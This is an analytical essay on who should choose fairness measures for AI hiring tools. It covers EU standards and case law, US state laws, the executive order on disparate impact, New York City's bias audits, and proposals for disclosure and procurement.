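France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), concludes in a discussion paper on algorithmic fairness that the choice of metrics, thresholds and correction methods "cannot be entirely standardised" and has to suit the context, the available data and the objective. The paper instead offers reference points for making these choices. A bank deciding on loans does need to worry about different errors from an employer choosing whom to interview. But this does not rule out a standard that sets different limits for different uses,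 such as one limit for hiring tools and another for credit scores.

The standard is also late. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the drafters aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June. Public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote, would come after that. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the standard as under development in July. DIN lists a draft dated November 2026. Drafts can change a lot during public enquiry. The standard on quality management, for example, drew 1,288 comments and failed its vote in January, although its final version was out by July.

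The standard could settle these choices, so it matters who writes it. Mittelstadt observes that manufacturers play the central role in standards bodies, while civil society groups play a secondary one and often lack the resources to take part. Applicants are therefore likely to have as little influence over the standard as they have over a developer's own definition of fairness.

### Thresholds and statistics in European courts

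If no standard sets how large a gap is too large, a court may have to decide. Mittelstadt's guide lists open challenges for equality bodies, including ambiguous thresholds, the use of statistical evidence, missing data, and the poor fit between fairness measures and legal concepts.

A British case shows how little guidance a percentage can give. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could comply. It added that a smaller disparity could also count as evidence if it persisted for a long time, and left the final assessment to the national court.

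The ratio of the rates at which women and men met the condition is 68.9 / 77.4 = 0.89, which would pass the US four-fifths rule. But 31.1% of women failed the condition, compared with 22.6% of men, so women lost protection about 1.4 times as often. The court did not say which comparison should count or how large a difference would be too large. The current directives use a different test, "particular disadvantage", and also give no number. The developer of a hiring tool can therefore learn from the case that a ratio of 0.89 may be acceptable, but could not safely adopt it as a tolerance.

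Rejected applicants have a more basic problem, because they do not have the figures. Under the directives, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, an engineer, without an interview, and she wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to that information, although a national court could take the company's refusal to disclose it into account.

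The AI Act could help here by creating records that equality bodies can use. Mittelstadt describes two powers that Article 77 gives these bodies. They can obtain the documentation that developers keep under the Act, and they can request further testing if it is insufficient. The Omnibus has since changed the first power. An equality body now asks the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act), which must get the documents from the developer or deployer where necessary. This adds a step but also gives the request a regulator's authority. There will be few records to request before December 2027, when developers of hiring tools must start keeping them.

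Even then, the records will contain the statistics the developer chose to calculate. If these are only error rates, an equality body would also need selection rates to argue that a group suffers a particular disadvantage.

### State laws that reward use of the AI RMF

Some US legislators have tried to encourage companies to use the AI RMF by giving those that do an advantage in court. Colorado's 2024 act, the most ambitious attempt, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. A deployer would have been presumed to have used reasonable care if it met the act's detailed requirements, which included a risk management programme that took account of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. A company that discovered and corrected a violation could also have defended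 itself by showing that it otherwise complied with such a framework.

Both firms in the earlier comparison could have qualified for these protections in Colorado by managing risk in an orderly way, whichever measure they had chosen.

The act never got that far. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, a federal lawsuit then challenged it, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's company xAI brought the suit, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. The complaint had some basis, since a company with a selection ratio of 0.64 could not have told from the act whether it was in breach. But the act covered only *unlawful* differences, and courts have been deciding since the 1970s which differences in impact are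 unlawful, without a fixed threshold.

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law. It removes the duty of care and the requirement for risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and CFO Dive found that it drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Without that duty, companies no longer need a presumption that they have met it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the new act focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, so neither version governs hiring tools in December 2026. A rejected applicant may gain more from a human review than from an employer's risk management file, but the new act gives employers less reason to look for patterns across all their applicants.

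The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. If the penalty for career breaks halves the number of women who get interviews, neither the developer nor the employer has broken the act unless there is other evidence that it meant to exclude women. The employer could still face a claim under Title VII, a federal law that Texas cannot change.

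Texas also offers a defence to a defendant that both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. This defence is a poor fit for intentional discrimination because people who intend to discriminate usually know they are doing it, although a large company might learn from a review that one of its departments had been discriminating.

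The Texas defence refers to the latest version of the profile, so it will change if NIST revises the document. The legislature has in effect let a federal agency update part of a state law, and the White House has given that agency instructions about the vocabulary it uses.

### The executive order on disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations where they include such liability, and to review pending investigations and lawsuits that rely on it.

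The order's main argument is that disparate-impact liability treats unequal outcomes as presumptively unlawful, which pushes employers to consider race in hiring so that they aren't sued. That danger is real, since a developer that lowered the cut-off for one group to reach a ratio of 0.8 would be treating individuals differently because of their race. However, an employer with a low ratio can also avoid liability lawfully by proving that its practice is job-related and necessary. And if liability required intent, applicants would have little protection against a tool that learned bias from old ratings, because perhaps nobody intended the result.

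An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under the disparate-impact test that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Suing will be harder without a federal agency's help, because an applicant usually knows only that one employer rejected her, while an investigator can demand the records of everyone who applied and calculate selection rates. A developer following the AI RMF has the same legal requirements under GOVERN 1.1 as before the order, although a federal agency is now less likely to enforce them.

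### New York City's impact ratios

Laws and standards generally do not name a fairness formula, but New York City is the exception. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use for hiring and promotion in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

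#### The calculation

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

This is the same calculation as in the four-fifths rule, so group B's impact ratio in the running example is 0.64.

For tools that only give scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

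Comparing groups at the median score can hide a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply, and 520 from group A and 480 from group B score above the median. The published audit would show applicants only the ratio of these shares, 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 150 from A and 50 from B, the ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

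The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations would reveal the disparity in the earlier example, where majority women and minority men did badly although overall rates were equal for both sexes and for the majority and the minority. Each of the two disadvantaged groups has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. The auditor may exclude from the ratios any category with less than 2% of the data (fewer than 40 people in a sample of 2,000), but must justify this and still report the category's size and rate.

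#### Which decisions the city makes

The rules settle several of the eight decisions that the Assessment List and the AI RMF leave to the developer, but the developer still has to choose the tolerance and the response.

| Decision | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Definition of fairness | Not stated, but the formula implies similar selection or scoring rates |
| Groups compared | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations; not age or disability |
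| Outcome counted | Being selected by the tool, or scoring above the median |
| Formula | Impact ratio |
| Tolerance | None |
| Test data | Past results from real use, or test data if there are too few |
| People consulted | An independent auditor; no duty to consult applicants |
| Response to a bad result | None required |

Barr and colleagues find New York City's rules reasonably detailed but note that even these do not define bias. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.64 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although anyone suing the employer under Title VII could use that ratio as evidence.

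The prescribed formula makes different firms' results comparable. The equalized-odds firm and the four-fifths firm would both have to give an auditor the data for the same ratio, and an employer could see that both tools scored 0.64. But the ratio doesn't account for who is qualified, so the public would see an improvement in the four-fifths firm's revised tool but wouldn't see the harm to group B's qualified applicants.

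#### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and applicant notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that 373 employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's decision. Under the city's rules, that means relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. The law clearly covers an employer that invites everyone who scores above 70, but not one whose recruiters treat the score as a minor factor. Employers judge for themselves whether they are covered. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool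 exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this state "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been that balanced, but employers with worse figures also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. Eighteen audits from employers that chose to publish are therefore not enough to establish how hiring tools in New York generally treat applicants.

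The State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in about two years. That count is a poor measure of how many problems there were, since applicants may not know that a tool rejected them. When the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, three quarters of those about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

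The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Unlike the students, the auditors could compare their findings with the department's, and the difference suggests that the department was missing many violations. But like the students, the auditors had found only potential violations. To confirm them, someone would need to know how much weight each company's recruiters gave to the tool, and company websites don't show that.

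## Should developers choose the measure?

New York City prescribes a formula for hiring tools, but elsewhere developers mostly choose for themselves. The argument for letting them do so runs as follows:

1. Fairness measures conflict, so somebody has to choose between them.
2. Which measure matters most depends on the context and the law.
3. The developer knows the context best.
4. Therefore the developer should choose the measure.

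Neither the expert group nor NIST states this argument, though it would explain why both leave the choice open. The claim that measures conflict is the most secure, because researchers have proved it for groups whose base rates differ. Tolerating small differences sometimes avoids the conflict, but the base rates in the hiring example are too far apart for that.

### Does the right measure depend on the context?

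The right measure of fairness clearly depends to some extent on what the system is for. Breast cancer is about a hundred times rarer in men than in women, so a screening tool that satisfied demographic parity between the sexes would be absurd. In a less extreme example from the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide to building fair algorithms, the city wants a fraud prediction model to avoid wrongly casting suspicion on particular groups, but wants a school admissions model to give each group the same probability of getting in.

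These examples show that the right measure varies between uses. The argument for letting developers choose works only if the right measure also varies between companies with the same use. Two developers that sell hiring tools to call centres deal with similar applicants and errors, and with the same laws. If one picks equalized odds and the other the four-fifths rule, the context does not explain the difference. A regulator could in principle set one measure for call-centre hiring and another for fraud detection. There are probably exceptions, such as an employer whose managers have underrated women for years. That employer has a particular reason to avoid measures that rely on those managers' ratings, and a regulator writing a rule for the whole sector might not know about the problem.

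In practice, context seems to influence the choice less than the argument suggests. According to the research reviewed in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), developers lack clear guidelines for selecting a measure and often follow legal requirements or their organisation's habits. They commonly use one measure for several protected characteristics. With the hiring tool, comparing selection rates may reveal a problem for women but miss one for blind applicants, who cannot submit the form.

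*I think this is fair* (2025) also reviews earlier work. It reports that 109 measures have been proposed, with more than 20 in wide use, and that experts tend to favour popular ones that are easy to implement. Ease of implementation is a sensible consideration for a small team, but it has no bearing on which applicants the tool treats unfairly.

### Who knows the context?

"Context" covers several kinds of knowledge, and in hiring they belong to different people.

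| What the choice depends on | Who probably knows most about it |
|---|---|
| How the team collected and cleaned the data | The developer |
| How many people the employer will interview, and how recruiters use the scores | The employer |
| Whether managers rate people fairly | The people they have rated |
| What stops capable people from applying | Applicants, and people who gave up |
| Which differences the employer would have to justify | Lawyers and, in the end, the courts |

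A developer that builds a tool for one employer can find out much of this by asking, but this is much harder for a developer that sells the same tool to fifty employers. Markus Borg and colleagues met a similar limit in 2021, when they applied the Assessment List to a driver-assistance system under development. They found most of the list applicable, but concluded that a supplier alone could not address the larger questions about society and the environment.

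Many developers also don't use their freedom to choose a measure. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build AI systems, with experience across 23 countries. Only three reported using explicit fairness measures. Twelve described little or no fairness evaluation, and eleven used ordinary performance figures, such as accuracy, as a substitute.

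Accuracy is a poor substitute for a fairness measure. In the running example, the tool is correct for 80% of the applicants in each group. If it rejected everyone in group B, it would be correct for the 800 unqualified applicants and wrong for the 200 qualified ones, so its accuracy for that group would still be 80%.

Sixteen of the 26 interviewees left fairness out of decisions about trade-offs with performance, usability or deadlines, and one called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Ten had no official documentation of fairness requirements. The sample is too small to estimate how common these practices are across the industry, and the interviews were about AI projects in general, not about companies that follow the Assessment List or the AI RMF. Still, the results make it hard to assume that developers who have discretion will use it.

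Older research points to practical obstacles. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten large companies and a survey of 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary, academic work concentrated on metrics and on removing bias from algorithms, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and with auditing systems when they had little demographic information. A developer with little demographic information may know which measure it wants but be unable to calculate it. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) cites a further finding that practitioners working on high-stakes decisions had difficulty identifying the most relevant stakeholders and demographic groups.

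Those who favor leaving the choice to developers could answer that developers should learn to choose better, and that nobody else could choose well without their technical help. Others do need that help, but this is only a reason to involve developers, not evidence that they know the context best.

People without technical training can also raise sensible objections to a measure once someone has explained it. In the *EARN Fairness* study (2024), participants considered several measures, including an "outcome test" similar to predictive parity. Three favoured it because it compares predictions with what happened. Two were uneasy about relying heavily on the model's predictions, and one of them pointed out that the model was only 76% accurate. These are remarks from only a few people, and they disagree, so consulting applicants would inform the choice but might not settle it.

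### From knowledge to authority

Even if the developer knew the context best, it would not follow that the developer should choose the measure. A surgeon knows more than the patient about the risks of an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. Likewise, expertise helps with the factual part of choosing between equalized odds and demographic parity, but the choice also depends on who should bear the harm from the tool's mistakes.

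The developer also benefits more from some measures than from others. The two firms compared earlier had identical tools, but the one that chose equalized odds could sell its tool at once, while the other had to rebuild. The first firm may have chosen in good faith, but any manager who had seen both results would know that equalized odds avoided the cost of rebuilding.

Radclyffe and colleagues make the related criticism that the Assessment List has organisations assess their own work. They expect the EU will need independent auditors for AI, like those who already check company accounts. An auditor would catch a false calculation, but could only confirm that the hiring tool's developer had met its own standard, whereas accountants check accounts against shared rules.

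Giving the choice to someone else does not remove conflicts of interest. Employers want to fill jobs cheaply and avoid lawsuits, and applicants from each group may prefer the measure that gives their group more interviews. A regulator has less at stake in any particular tool and would have plenty of measures to choose from. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 63 publications and found that, among the expert group's seven requirements, research on fairness had produced the most advanced quantitative criteria. They also found significant barriers to standardising the evaluation of trustworthy AI.

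A regulator would have to make the same value judgment as the developer, and might make it badly. But a regulator can hold a public consultation and publish its reasons, and a court can review its decision. Rejected applicants have no comparable way to challenge a choice made by the developer's product team.

### Do the two documents lead to better choices?

Letting developers choose the fairness measure would be less worrying if the Assessment List and the AI RMF reliably led them to choose carefully. There is little evidence on whether they do, and most of it comes from people assessing their own systems.

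Amram, Cignoni and colleagues (2022), in *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, applied the Assessment List to an AI tool that supports the diagnosis of melanoma, a skin cancer. They concluded that yes-or-no answers were not enough, and that answering all the questions took expertise from several disciplines. They suggest that an independent adviser could help interpret phrases such as "an adequate working definition of fairness". The expert group dropped that phrase after the trial, but a developer working with the final version could use the same help. The interpretation could matter a great deal for a melanoma tool, which might miss more cancers on dark skin if its training images showed mostly pale skin. Comparing false negative rates between skin tones could reveal this, but comparing overall accuracy might hide it because most people examined do not have cancer.

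*Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022) draws on experience of guiding several AI teams through ethical assessments. Gavornik and colleagues consider the list a suitable core for such work, but they found that recommendations like "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system" would not help a team work out concrete countermeasures. They had more success using the questions to start a discussion and then filling in a table that listed the people affected, likelihood, impact and response for each risk. For a facial recognition system, one response was a separate entrance for people who did not want to be scanned. This is a position paper based on experience, without a comparison group, so it cannot show how the teams would have done without the list.

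Other users were more satisfied. Rajamäki and colleagues report that the partners in their project found the web tool reliable and easy to use. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical members assessed its own industrial system, which scored very well on fairness. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which fairness measure the team used, or whether it used one.

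Radclyffe and colleagues criticise these scores for two further reasons. An organisation cannot compare its result with those of similar organisations, and the tool ignores how dangerous a system is. The same answers would produce the same diagram for a system that allocates aeroplane seats and one that controls the flight. A developer of hiring tools therefore cannot learn from its score whether its work on fairness is normal for the industry or adequate. Radclyffe and colleagues analysed the tool's design but did not test it on users.

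In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had language models play staff at a consumer lending business who were putting the AI RMF into practice. The simulated staff generally understood their roles and turned the framework into local activity. The framework fitted a self-contained model for assessing loan applications better than a language-model assistant built into loan officers' daily work. Reducing risk was harder than producing activity, as one might fear from a voluntary framework with no pass mark. However, simulated employees have no bonuses or sales targets, and the language models may have been trained on more material about the AI RMF than most real loan officers have read, so the study is more useful for suggesting where adoption might fail than for showing how often it does.

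There appears to be no published trial comparing systems built by teams that used one of these documents with systems built by comparable teams that did not. So nobody knows whether either document changes which measure developers choose, or whether fewer qualified people lose out as a result. Nobody seems to have tested whether two teams that apply the same document to the same system choose the same measure. An experiment on the choice of measure would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give forty teams the same applicant data and job description, give half of them the Playbook, and record what each team measured and why.

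### The case for public authority

The argument against letting developers choose the measure is that the choice is a value judgment. In the running example, it decides whether 180 more people from group B get an interview. Applicants did not appoint the developer to decide this, and most cannot avoid the tool if they want the job. On this view, such a decision needs the authority of a legislature or of a regulator accountable to one.

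But companies already make many decisions that affect who gets a job, such as requiring a driving licence or advertising in one newspaper instead of another, and the law only sets limits on them. Supporters of public authority have to explain why a fairness measure is different. One reason is its scale. If the developer sells its tool to fifty employers with applicants like those in the example, its choice affects 9,000 interviews, and an applicant who loses out at one employer may lose out at the next for the same reason. Another reason is that the choice is harder to see. Applicants can see and complain about a driving licence requirement, but they will rarely know that the developer preferred one formula to another.

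Letting developers choose the measure also makes it easy for them to pick a flattering result. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) used data from a US survey of medical expenditure to train a model that predicted how much health care people would use, and compared Black and white people on 12 measures. Eight measures indicated a bias against Black people and four a bias against white people. A developer who could report just one of the 12 could have supported either conclusion.

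Developers can also influence the result, less visibly, by choosing which groups to compare. On the equal opportunity measure, the gap between Black and white people was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The interval excludes zero, so the gap was statistically significant. But the dataset contained 134 yes-or-no characteristics, and testing them all could produce about seven false alarms by chance. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each gap. With that correction, the interval ran from 9.3 points in the other direction to 33.4, and the gap was no longer significant. The correction is good practice for a researcher searching for differences, but it also gives a company that hopes to find none a reason to test a hundred irrelevant characteristics alongside race.

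Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers choose the groups and consider which measure is appropriate before they analyse the data, and that they justify the measure. In the longer run they favour pre-registration, in which researchers file their plan before they collect or analyse any data. A developer could do this by depositing its measure, groups and tolerance with an auditor before the first test, so that it could not adjust the tolerance to fit the result. Pre-registration would be less effective with an experienced developer, who may know from earlier products that base rates differ and that its system will score badly on demographic parity.

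### What a fixed measure would not solve

A developer can also game a measure that someone else has set. Suppose a regulator required a selection ratio of at least 0.8 for interviews. An employer whose tool selects 500 people from group A and 320 from group B could invite another 80 from group B without intending to hire them, raising the ratio to 400 / 500 = 0.8. If the employer had planned to offer jobs to 100 people from A and 64 from B, it could still make only those offers.

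Developers can do something similar with versions of a tool, even by accident. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, each of which would select 40% of men and 34% of women in the long run, and tests each on a different sample of 200 men and 200 women. Chance moves the measured gap by about five points either way, so each version has a 15% chance of showing a gap of one point or less. There is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 20 will show such a gap. The developer picks that version, reports that it is nearly balanced, and then finds a gap of about six points among real applicants.

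Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall named this problem "d-hacking" in 2024 and argued that regulation should require methods for checking that fairness results hold up on other data. Amsterdam had already encountered a similar problem. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and adjusted the training data because an early version wrongly flagged too many non-Dutch applicants. In a live pilot in 2023 the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city dropped the model. A rule about which formula to use would not have prevented this bias, which testing on new applicants revealed.

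Fixed measures can also be unsuitable for particular cases. A regulator that set measures for each sector would not demand equal rates of breast cancer diagnosis in men and women, but it could still write a hiring rule that made no sense for a company with six deaf applicants or for a language model that writes summaries. It could allow exceptions, but each one would return some of the choice to the developer.

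A regulator that fixed both a formula and a minimum score could also push employers towards unlawful methods. Title VII bars US employers from setting different cut-offs for different races to reach a required selection ratio. EU law restricts automatic preferences too. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen's public service that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

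This last objection and the one about token interviews apply mainly to rules that set a score a tool must reach. A rule that only requires developers to report certain figures gives them less reason to manipulate those figures, and it lets them explain when a measure fits badly.

### Fixing what developers report

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined how European courts decide discrimination cases. They found that judges decide case by case whom to compare, how large a disadvantage must be, what evidence counts, and whether the employer can justify the disadvantage. They regard this flexibility as valuable, but it also means that a developer cannot turn EU equality law into a formula for a tool to apply.

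They nevertheless want courts and claimants to have some consistent figures to start from, and propose *conditional demographic disparity*. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, first overall and then among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. For the running example, with the work sample as that respect, the figures are:

| Applicants compared | Group B's share of those selected | Group B's share of those rejected |
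|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 39% | 58% |
| Those who passed the work sample | 29% | 29% |
| Those who failed it | 62% | 62% |

Group B does badly overall, but the disparity necessarily disappears among people with the same result on the work sample, because this tool satisfies equalized odds. Whether the table shows a problem therefore depends on whether the work sample is a legitimate basis for comparison, which is what the two firms disagreed about. The proposal leaves that question open but moves it from the developer to a judge, who can hear both sides.

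The figures need careful presentation because averaging can hide disparities. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, software that calculates this measure, averages the disparities across subgroups, weighted by their size. The four-fifths firm's revised tool selected fewer qualified people and more unqualified people from group B. Among those who passed the work sample, B made up 20% of the people selected and 50% of those rejected. Among those who failed, B made up 75% of the people selected and 56% of those rejected. These disparities run in opposite directions, so their average is only about two percentage points. A court that saw only the average would think the tool nearly balanced.

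Johann Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt apply similar thinking to the standards for the EU AI Act in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). Standards bodies could decide what fairness requires, but they lack democratic legitimacy. They could look for an existing consensus, but where none exists the decision goes back to developers. Laux and his co-authors prefer a third option, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use would then use that information to make the value judgments.

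For the hiring tool, the developer would have to publish both selection rates and error rates, whichever measure it preferred. An employer choosing between the four-fifths firm's old and new versions could then see both the extra interviews for group B and the loss to its qualified applicants. Any works council could argue about which matters more. Applicants would still have no representative in that discussion, and the employer has interests of its own. A disclosure requirement also might not lead to disclosure. New York City requires employers to publish the results of one formula, but few have done so.

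There is some disagreement about how many fairness measures developers should report. Meding and Hagendorff warn that reporting all of them may be inappropriate, because different measures reflect different ideas of fairness and can contradict one another. They would generally report only measures with a sound justification. But they accept that a full set can expose hidden moral assumptions, and they want anyone who publishes one to explain why some results should be disregarded. When the developer has a financial interest in the answer, publishing the full set with explanations seems safer, because readers have no way to recover a missing figure and can simply ignore an extra one.

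### Guides that steer the choice

Some public bodies leave the choice with the organisation but try to structure it. Amsterdam's handbook includes a "fairness tree", which the University of Chicago developed. A team answers a series of questions and arrives at one of ten measures. For the hiring tool, the main questions would be:

1. Does the team care more about how many people from each group the tool selects, or about its errors? A team that cares about selection rates ends at demographic parity, or at equal numbers from each group.
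2. If it cares about errors, does it trust the labels, such as managers' ratings? If not, it goes to *counterfactual fairness*, which concerns whether the decision would change if the person's protected characteristic were different.
3. If it trusts them, does selection punish people or help them? An interview helps.
4. Can the employer help most of the people who need it, or only a small fraction? If only a small fraction, the team ends at equal opportunity.

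A team has to consider prejudiced ratings to complete the decision tree, and neither the Assessment List nor the AI RMF has such a direct question about them. The City of Amsterdam also recommends that the team meet with data scientists, decision makers and a representative sample of the people affected, and simulate different results there to make the disagreement concrete.

But the tree still requires a value judgment, most of it in the opening question, which the two firms would answer differently. The handbook's advice that readers can generally trust the labels in most datasets is also too relaxed for hiring. Its section on demographic parity gives the formula for the selection rate but mistakenly calls it "Positive Predictive Value", so a team that went by the name would calculate predictive parity instead. On tolerance, the city mentions the four-fifths rule and then advises teams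 to set their own threshold for each use.

Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs published a more recent guide as part of a set for managing the risk of bias. Researchers at the Estonian technology company Cybernetica wrote the guide. Cybernetica's *Understanding AI bias* describes the set's main resource as a workbook of prompting questions and examples.

*Algorithmic bias risk management guideline* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem by giving five definitions of fairness for loans to men and women. A bank could ignore gender, set separate thresholds for each gender, match the share of women among borrowers to their share among applicants, give qualified men and women equal chances, or make its predictions equally accurate for both. The guideline says that all five contradict each other, but this is slightly overstated, because separate thresholds are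 a method that a bank could use to give qualified men and women equal chances. Like NIST, the Estonian guideline leaves the choice to the organisation, which decides in light of the system's purpose, its own risk tolerance, business requirements and the law.

The guideline is more specific than NIST about what a tolerance might look like. One of its examples is bias causing unreasonable financial losses to 0.1% of a system's users. Such limits are easy to understand and keep attention on people instead of ratios, but they can also hide discrimination. If a system has 100,000 users, 0.1% is 100 people. If all 100 are among the system's 500 deaf users, it harms one in five deaf users and still meets the limit.

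Bogdanov and colleagues recommend that organisations decide during design which population groups a system must work for and how it should behave when it has to compromise, and then write this into the procurement or development requirements. An employer buying a hiring tool could state in its tender that it wants equal true positive rates and a selection ratio of at least 0.8, and ask bidders to explain any shortfall. The developer would still supply the technical knowledge, but the employer would have chosen the measures before seeing anybody's results. One practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues said that fairness lost priority unless somebody had explicitly made it a product requirement, which suggests this approach could work. Nobody seems to have tested whether such tenders lead to fairer tools.
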